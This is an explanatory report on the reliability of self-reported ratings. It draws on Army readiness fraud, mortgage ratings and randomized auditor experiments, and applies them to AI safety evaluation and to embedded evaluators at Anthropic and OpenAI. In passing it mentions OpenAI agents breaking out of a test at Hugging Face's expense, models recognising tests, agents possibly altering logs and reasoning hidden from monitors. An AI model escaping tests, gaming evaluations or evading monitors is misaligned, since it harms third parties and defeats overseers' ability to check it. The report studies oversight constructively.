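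The Army has a separate rating, C-5, for units that headquarters has taken out of action to rebuild or reorganise. Active units that return from deployment report C-5 for 180 days and need permission to extend this. A newly formed unit that has reached C-3 can't go back to C-5 if it deteriorates. The AI Safety Index could similarly give companies that disclose too little to grade a mark of "insufficient evidence" that turns into an F after a year. This would be fairer than an immediate F and would still give companies a reason to disclose more.

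### What officers told Wong and Gerras

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines what happens when officers have to certify more work than they can do. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers then working at the US Army War College, spoke with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, former battalion and brigade commanders, and Pentagon staff.

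*Lying to Ourselves: Dishonesty in the Army Profession* doesn't give an exact number of participants, explain how they were chosen, or count how many admitted to a false report. Its claim that officers routinely lie is therefore stronger than its method can support. But officers of different ranks in different places described the same habits, often with the same slang, which is good evidence that the habits were common.

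Most of the examples also concern mandatory courses and paperwork rather than C-levels. The training part of a unit's C-level covers only the unit's essential tasks, so a forged certificate for an online course doesn't make that rating false.

The study's best-known figures are 297 and 256. Company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, which is 41 days, or 16%, too many. Wong had published this comparison in 2002, so it was 13 years old when *Lying to Ourselves* came out. A commander who did nothing but mandatory training could have completed at most

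256 ÷ 297 = 86%

of it. There was also more recent evidence. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks in the Army's deployment cycle.

Officers usually denied at first that they had ever reported anything false. After about 20 minutes they started talking about "fudging" or "checking the box" and gave examples. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had his platoons gather around their radios and told them, "Don't touch girls," so that he could report that his soldiers had done their quarterly training on preventing sexual assault.

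Some of the false reports were about readiness itself. A captain said his unit had reported for months that 90% of its vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone told him to move them. He thought the figure didn't matter and only filled a box on a slide.

### How a false signature became routine

Wong and Gerras explain this with the psychological concept of ethical fading, in which people stop seeing that a decision has a moral side. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for something that didn't happen. After doing it many times, he sees it as just a way to get through the paperwork. Ticking a box is also easier than lying to a superior's face, especially when it seems that nobody will read the report.

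As part of performance reviews, Army rules required a counselling session every quarter, and the officer and two superiors had to sign that it had taken place. The sessions rarely happened, so officers made up dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

Officers justified these reports to themselves by reasoning that the requirement was stupid or that the lie protected their soldiers. But they disagreed about which requirements were trivial, and some lies concerned serious matters. After a bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement during a handover, a captain lied about how far one of them had stood from the blast. An accurate report could have led the Army to evacuate that lieutenant for a possible brain injury, and the captain feared that his men would die without a leader.

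### Careers and superiors

The Army has tried to limit how much depends on these reports. An earlier edition of the readiness regulation, which GlobalSpec reproduces in part, calls the status report "not a unit report card" and tells superiors not to use it to compare commanders. Officers still believed the reports had consequences. One told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reported that 85% of the company had taken a course would look like a failure, because every other company commander had reported that everyone had taken it. Reporting 85% could hurt a commander's chance of promotion only because the others are lying.

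Superiors had reasons not to check. Pentagon staff said they didn't trust the compliance data, and one admitted he had submitted false figures himself when he was in a unit. One brigade commander's report was due on Friday, so his companies sent theirs on Wednesday and described events that hadn't happened yet. Everyone up to the battalion commander knew this. As long as nobody objected, the slides stayed green and Congress got its answers on time. Wong and Gerras add that the long list of requirements gave senior leaders plausible deniability if something went wrong.

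The clearest distortion of a readiness rating involved foreign forces that US units worked alongside. A colonel explained that these forces' ratings went down when a new American unit arrived and back up when it was about to leave, so each unit could claim that its partners had improved. This could be repeated with every deployment. Campbell had heard of the same trick in schools, where scores on a first test were depressed so that later scores would show improvement.

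Staff at AI developers can also feel pressure to report good news, as the rushed testing of GPT-4o suggests. A captain who misses a deadline can't rewrite the requirement and would be tempted to change the date on the form, but a developer can rewrite it, as Anthropic did after finishing a round of tests late.

AI companies therefore have less need to lie about compliance, and more of the distortion is in the rules themselves, where outsiders can at least see the changes. As governments impose requirements that companies can't amend, safety teams will be in a position more like the captain's, and false reports will become more likely.

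### The Army's response and the GAO's findings

Wong and Gerras want the Army to admit the problem, cut the number of requirements, and use sampling or audits for minor matters instead of asking officers to vouch for compliance. They also want leaders to accept reports of 85% compliance in some areas, which is about the share of requirements that units had time to meet according to the 2002 figures.

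The Army's own war college published the study, and the Center for Army Leadership later released a clip of the two men's lecture in a video by Mcdonald. The Army deserves credit for this openness, and few AI companies would publish a similar study of their own staff. But company commanders still have no more time to meet the Army's requirements.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assesses readiness from outside the military. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that US military readiness had declined over two decades. The Army's Chinook helicopter, for example, missed its availability goal every year from 2015 to 2024. Minadeo and Wilson (2025), in *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds*, report equally poor results from a GAO review of 11 Army vehicles.

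These findings concern worn-out equipment and missing mechanics, not lying. If anything, they suggest that military data aren't always overly favorable, since the GAO relied heavily on the services' own figures, which showed missed goals. The actual situation could still be worse than those figures show.

The GAO also found bad data with no sign of dishonesty. The Navy did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty because they were ill or on loan to another ship, so a ship could have enough sailors on paper but too few on board. In 2024 the GAO found that unreliable crewing data had kept the Navy from knowing how large its gaps in skill and experience were. The Navy partially agreed with 11 recommendations for fixing this, and as of February 2026 it still had to act on them.

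The Department of Defense generally agreed with nearly 200 recommendations in the work that Maurer summarised, but still has to act on more than 150. Even an auditor with good access and the backing of Congress can't make the department fix the problems it finds.

### Who paid for mortgage ratings

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold them in slices. Investors in the top slice were the last to lose money if borrowers defaulted, so that slice usually got a rating of AAA, the safest grade. The bank that created the security chose the agency and paid for the rating. This was a problem because, as a speech in the Congressional Record (2013) describes, the bank could go to Fitch or Standard & Poor's (S&P) if Moody's wouldn't give a security AAA.

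According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 of them in 2006 alone, an average of about 25 a day. Figures from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee show that the three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products.

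Most of those top ratings turned out to be wrong. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that starting in July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the "vast majority" of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies" (quoted in Lizarraga, 2023, *Ending SEC Reliance on Credit Ratings*).

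### Shopping for a rating

A bank that shops around can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, because it can pick the luckiest assessment, as a developer can after privately testing several chatbots. Agencies that know the bank is comparing them also have a reason to be lenient, which inflates ratings further.

*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) looked for signs of ratings shopping in securities that banks built from slices of other securities. Agencies later downgraded slices with one rating more often than slices with several. This is consistent with shopping, because a bank that shows investors only one rating may have rejected worse ones. It isn't proof, since a bank might also pay for only one rating to save money. Slices rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch, so S&P's ratings were probably somewhat inflated.

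### Bad models or bad incentives

The agencies may instead have believed their ratings but had the wrong models. High-risk mortgages were fairly new, and there was little data on how they would perform if house prices fell. Their models also depended on how likely borrowers were to default at the same time.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a security contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if at least four of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is

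1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.3%

If the ten loans always default together, the chance is 10%, nearly eight times as high, even though no single loan is riskier. The real securities were far from independent. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that more than half of the assets in the securities it studied were in home equity loans, and about three-quarters of the securities consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006.

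An honest mistake of this kind can look like gaming, because an agency that applies one wrong assumption to thousands of securities will misrate them all in the same direction. The same could happen in AI if several raters relied on one benchmark that models had learned to recognise. Errors in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty when the ratings share a method.

The Senate subcommittee found that Moody's and S&P knew as early as 2006 that high-risk mortgages were going bad but kept giving investment-grade ratings for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Former Moody's analysts blamed the company's pursuit of market share. Most likely, the agencies began with poor models and had little financial reason to look for the faults, but by late 2006 the poor models were less of an excuse.

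The penalties for lenient credit ratings also failed to deter agencies. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for a lenient one were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

### The proposal to assign the rater

On May 13, 2010, the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's amendment to stop issuers from choosing which agency gave a new product its first rating. The Securities and Exchange Commission would have set up a board to choose the agency instead. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* describes the aim as ending "shopping around". Barr (2010), in *No Franken-scare for Moody's*, reported that investors doubted the plan would do the agencies further financial damage.

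In June, Senate and House negotiators replaced the amendment with a requirement for a study, a change that Inside Mortgage Finance's *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* (2010) called a major victory for the agencies. The final law told the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which allowed the SEC to do nothing.

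SEC staff finished the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, and the commission expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC rule, and other ways of paying the agencies. The staff recommended a discussion, and the SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on May 14, 2013, just over three years after the Senate vote. That July, a senator complained that ratings shopping "continues to this day". Rutkowski, in *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, later sent the SEC a Brookings Institution paper that urged the commission to assign raters at random.

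The SEC did finish a different reform in June 2023, when it took the last step in removing references to credit ratings from its own rules. This reduces pressure from buyers, because an investor who doesn't need a high rating to satisfy a regulation has less reason to welcome an inflated one. Governments that plan to write AI safety grades into their purchasing rules would be doing the opposite.

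The main argument against assignment is that agencies with guaranteed work have less reason to improve. Scholl makes this point about AI auditors, for whom some reformers want a competitive market. The objection is weaker for the credit rating agencies because, before 2008, they competed largely to please banks rather than to be accurate. Assignment wouldn't have corrected a mistake that all the agencies' models shared, but it would have removed the penalty for an agency that noticed the mistake and acted on it. Economists have since tested random assignment on the auditors of polluting factories.

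### How far the comparison goes

| | Army units | Mortgage securities | Developers' ratings of their own models | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | The commander | A rating agency | The developer | Seven outside experts |
| Who pays | The Army | The issuing bank | The developer | The Future of Life Institute, with volunteer experts |
| Can the graded party choose the rater? | It rates itself | Yes | It rates itself | No |
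| What can expose a bad rating | An inspection or a deployment | Defaults | An incident or an independent test | An incident, a leak or an independent test |

A public body that assigned outside evaluators would solve only part of the problem in AI. It would help where developers now pick their own evaluators, as OpenAI did when it signed up Apollo Research and three others. But as long as the evaluators' findings were only advice, OpenAI's leadership would still make the final decision on its models' ratings.

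Bad AI ratings may also last longer than bad mortgage ratings did. Borrowers default every month, so agencies and investors could see by 2006 that something was wrong with thousands of securities. There are far fewer cases in AI, so a lenient rater can go for years without an obvious failure. The harm also falls on different people. Investors who bought bad securities lost their own money, but when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, the victim was Hugging Face. Scholl suggests that some AI customers might prefer a lenient auditor, because neither they nor the developer would suffer all the harm from a disaster.

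The Future of Life Institute's index avoids the credit rating agencies' main problem but shares another with the Pentagon's staff, who depended on figures from the people they were supposed to oversee. Unlike the Army, which presented its figures on green slides, the institute admits this problem to its readers.

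## Field experiments on auditors: polluting factories and village roads

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that ended this arrangement for about half the factories in two regions. Those factories' auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

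### Why the old audits were unreliable

The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspectors were failing to enforce pollution limits. An audit firm visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules limit each audit team to 15 plants a year, bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

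But before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Prices also suggested this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. An auditor who did all the work at the usual price would have lost money, so many were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly reviewed them.

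### The four changes

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
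- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

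The researchers also needed true emissions for plants under the old system to compare it with the new one. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to back-check plants in both groups, without warning auditors that plants under the old system might be checked. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey collected 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants.

### Reports just under the limit

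The limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that looked legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

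Under the new system, that share fell to about 5%. Auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often for plants under the new one. This largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that a reputable auditor isn't enough to ensure honest reports, since the same firm could be fairly truthful about plants it was assigned and much less so about plants that paid it.

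Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system, almost entirely because water pollution fell. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator gave closure warnings or cut off utilities for more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of those less than one and a half times the limit.

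Around 30% of plants filed no report each year under either system, and better auditors did not change that. The researchers think especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors in a longer trial. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, reported that the Gujarat regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

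### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new system got all four parts of the package, so comparing it with the old system shows only their combined effect. Testing every combination of the parts would have split the 473 plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each for a clear answer.

There is some evidence that accuracy pay made auditors' reports more accurate. When it began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although the plants seem to have been getting cleaner. But this compares one year with another, and something else may have changed too. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors whose work under the old system had recently been back-checked then reported more accurately for other plants under that system, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

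The parts probably also depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can pocket the higher pay or pass it back to the client. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to invent them. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package might therefore get less than a quarter of the benefit, or none.

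### More inspections of the same factories

During the same period, the team tested whether the regulator could get results by inspecting more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes 960 highly polluting plants, of which 481 got extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, which averages about three visits a year.

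Compliance rose only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The experiment required inspectors to choose plants at random. Left to itself, the regulator might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

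Random back-checks still make sense because their purpose is to deter auditors from cheating. Auditors have to believe that somebody could repeat any of their readings. If the checks were predictable, they would know where they could safely cheat. An inspector looking for the worst polluters, however, does better by following suspicions. An AI regulator with a small staff would need some of both, with random checks on evaluators' results and targeted visits to the developers that worry it most.

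### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested a much larger increase in auditing. The 608 Javanese villages in the study were each about to surface a road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Before construction began, Olken had officials in 283 of the villages told that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

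Engineers working for Olken then estimated what each road had cost. They dug ten holes in it to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost in building, so they also built four short test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, to measure the normal loss. They counted any spending the village claimed above their estimate as missing.

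About 28% of spending was missing in villages without the promised audits and 19% in villages with them. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one of his statistical models gives only five, which could be due to chance. The engineers finished before the final audits, so the threat of an audit probably caused most of the reduction. According to J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption*, an audit cost $500 and left a village $245 better off after all costs.

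Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors were competent enough to give worse administrative scores to villages where more money had disappeared. But most of what they found was poor procedure, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, which rarely proves theft. Losses fell furthest, to about 6%, in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

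Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. They may have been good workers, but Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation.

He also tried to get villagers to monitor the spending by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total losses hardly changed. Theft of wages fell, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while no individual had a particular reason to check the quantity of rock. Publishing more AI safety documents could also have little effect, because few customers would gain enough from checking them to make the effort.

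### When inflating a rating pays

Both experiments fit a simple condition. For someone who cares only about money, inflating a rating pays when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from inflating it, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss if caught.

Suppose an AI developer would gain $50 million by launching two weeks early on an inflated safety rating, and would lose $500 million in fines and customers if anyone exposed it. Inflating the rating is profitable as long as p, the chance of exposure, is below 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. If the only risk is a 4% chance of an audit, the expected loss is at most $20 million, so the developer still profits. A 20% chance of a back-check that always exposes the truth raises the expected loss to $100 million, which makes inflating unprofitable. But if the back-check exposes only two in five false ratings, p is 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%, and the expected loss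 of $40 million is again less than the gain. The same problem limited the Indonesian audits, which were certain to happen but unlikely to produce proof.

An auditor gains from a false report mainly by keeping a client it would lose by telling the truth. Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million in future profit from one developer and $25 million from all its clients together, and would lose all of them if someone exposed a false report. Inflating the results is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. For a small evaluator that expects $6 million in total, including $5 million from the same developer, the threshold is 83%. Few checks could make exposure that likely, so an evaluator that depends on one big customer is a poor choice of watchdog even if its staff are excellent.

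If a public body assigns the evaluator and pays it from a pool, the evaluator's future work no longer depends on pleasing the developer. It then gains from a false report only what it saved by skipping tests, say $200,000. The chance of exposure needed to deter a false report falls to 0.8% for the large evaluator and about 3% for the small one, which occasional back-checks could provide. A secret payment from the developer would raise the gain again. Paying auditors for accuracy also helps because they lose money for being wrong, even if nobody proves that they lied.

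The condition leaves out conscience, which keeps some people honest even when cheating would be profitable. It also treats a company as one person, but a manager who gets a bonus for launching on time may have left by the time the company pays the fine.

### Which AI claims allow a back-check

A chimney emits smoke every day, so a second person can measure it soon after the first. Some claims about AI are similar.

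| Claim | How to check it again | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A test score | Rerun a random part of the test on the same saved model with the same settings | The model may recognise the test both times |
| The number of incidents during testing | Read a random sample of the logs | People or AI agents may have altered or deleted records |
| Who can copy the model's weights | Try to copy a harmless dummy file with the same protections from an ordinary staff account, without warning | The company may change the permissions a day later |
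| When testing finished | Compare the stated date with time-stamped files | The testing may have been on time but poor |

Test scores vary by chance, as pollution does, so anyone alleging fraud first needs to calculate how likely the mismatch was to arise by chance. Suppose a developer reports 20 failures in 1,000 runs (2%) and a back-checker finds 12 in 200 (6%). If the true failure rate were the same both times, a back-check rate at least this high would occur only about 0.4% of the time. If the back-checker instead found 2 failures in 50 runs (4%), the rate would still be double the developer's but would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

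The Gujarat auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. An unannounced back-check can catch this at a factory, but it is less useful for a model that recognises a test from its content.

Most claims about a model's future behaviour can't be back-checked. When Anthropic calls the risk from a model "very low", there is no measurement to repeat. A second group of experts could read the same evidence and disagree, but that would be a second opinion. Outsiders can still check the facts behind the judgement. For example, they could interview the 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 and find out whether the published summary matched their views, though not whether those views were right.

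If back-checks covered only scores and logs, developers would have more reason to make their judgements optimistic instead, just as the Indonesian officials may have switched from stealing gravel to hiring relatives. A rating that depends heavily on judgements a checker cannot repeat therefore deserves less trust, even if every number in it has passed a check.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year for a fairly standard job, while few organisations can test a leading model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where that learning is expensive, and caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The Gujarat plants cleaned up because they faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI developer would have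 less effect if nobody was able and willing to act on it.

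## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators from outside organisations work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators use the developer's internal systems and talk to its staff, so they can see much more than someone who tests a finished model. The companies still choose who evaluates them, unlike the factories in the Gujarat experiment, which lost the right to choose who measured their pollution. Both companies have also kept more control over what the evaluators can tell the public than over what they can see.

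### The September pledges

On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, quotes both phrases.

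The table compares three of the deals that followed. Anthropic announced the first two in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Apollo Research announced the third in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
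| Who pays | No fee reported | No fee reported | No fee reported, but OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| People | Six | No number reported | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Long enough to review one chapter of a risk report | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Limited to a narrow investigation | Selected models, training data and monitoring records that bear on four claims |
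| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | More than for METR | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, and material withheld for security, technical or trade-secret reasons |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No terms reported | With staff OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval | Yes, in two reports |
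| Redactions | Narrow categories, according to Anthropic | Anthropic approves the whole text | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them in public | No such right reported | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

### Anthropic's three tiers

CNA reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far.

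Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and desks. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share architectural details when they really matter. This exception could be important because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning outside the text that monitors read. Apart from withholding the architecture, Anthropic has largely kept its promise to give METR access.

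Anthropic hasn't kept the promise on publication for every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its review. Requiring approval is easier to defend on this subject than on most, because a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But the requirement covers SecureBio's conclusions as well as any dangerous details. Anthropic also says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

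METR's experience shows how much a company can remove without a veto. On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, not only the narrow categories it had described in October.

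METR used its right to disclose all this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see that kind of evidence for themselves, and instead they have to trust METR's judgement. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR doesn't profit when Anthropic launches a model.

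### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is looking for subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
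- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the monitoring system. Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps, as ITPro reports.

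Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal is evidence of independence, but a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

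These arrangements give evaluators less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is on the list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

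The evaluators have said that their access is limited. In September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need employee-level access, and it calls its deal a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. By early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo will struggle to test a claim about everything OpenAI's models have done in internal use. Transluce also said that its access fell short of an employee's.

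Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right, since an employee can usually read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge, and the agreements may well satisfy those commitments.

### What employees tell Apollo

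Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can look for logs that prove it. If it can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. OpenAI then learns what one of its employees said, and can probably guess which one, because Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, readers learn that an attestation is missing, but they may not be able to tell whether it concerned something trivial or alarming.

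There is a case for a rule like this, because employees can be wrong and outsiders can hold OpenAI to a formal statement that later proves false. But OpenAI could have protected itself from mistakes with a right to have its reply printed next to the employee's account. In October, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would be much harder to reconcile with an attestation rule.

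UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical infeasibility or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will struggle to enforce this promise, since it would have to know what OpenAI withheld.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

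OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding that summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal safeguards, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA, someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

The two researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. A back-check would be useful here, because a tester could simply repeat whatever worked the first time.

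OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose on their own whether it had. But in October, OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions. The pilot either was an exception or took place before that practice applied.

The pilot shows that embedding can work even on a small scale. Similarly, METR says one of its staff members found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems in three weeks earlier in 2026. Both companies have capable security staff but still benefited from inviting someone who approached the systems differently. But outsiders can't judge from a summary how serious the weaknesses were or how safe OpenAI is now.

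### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case about the risks its models pose. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

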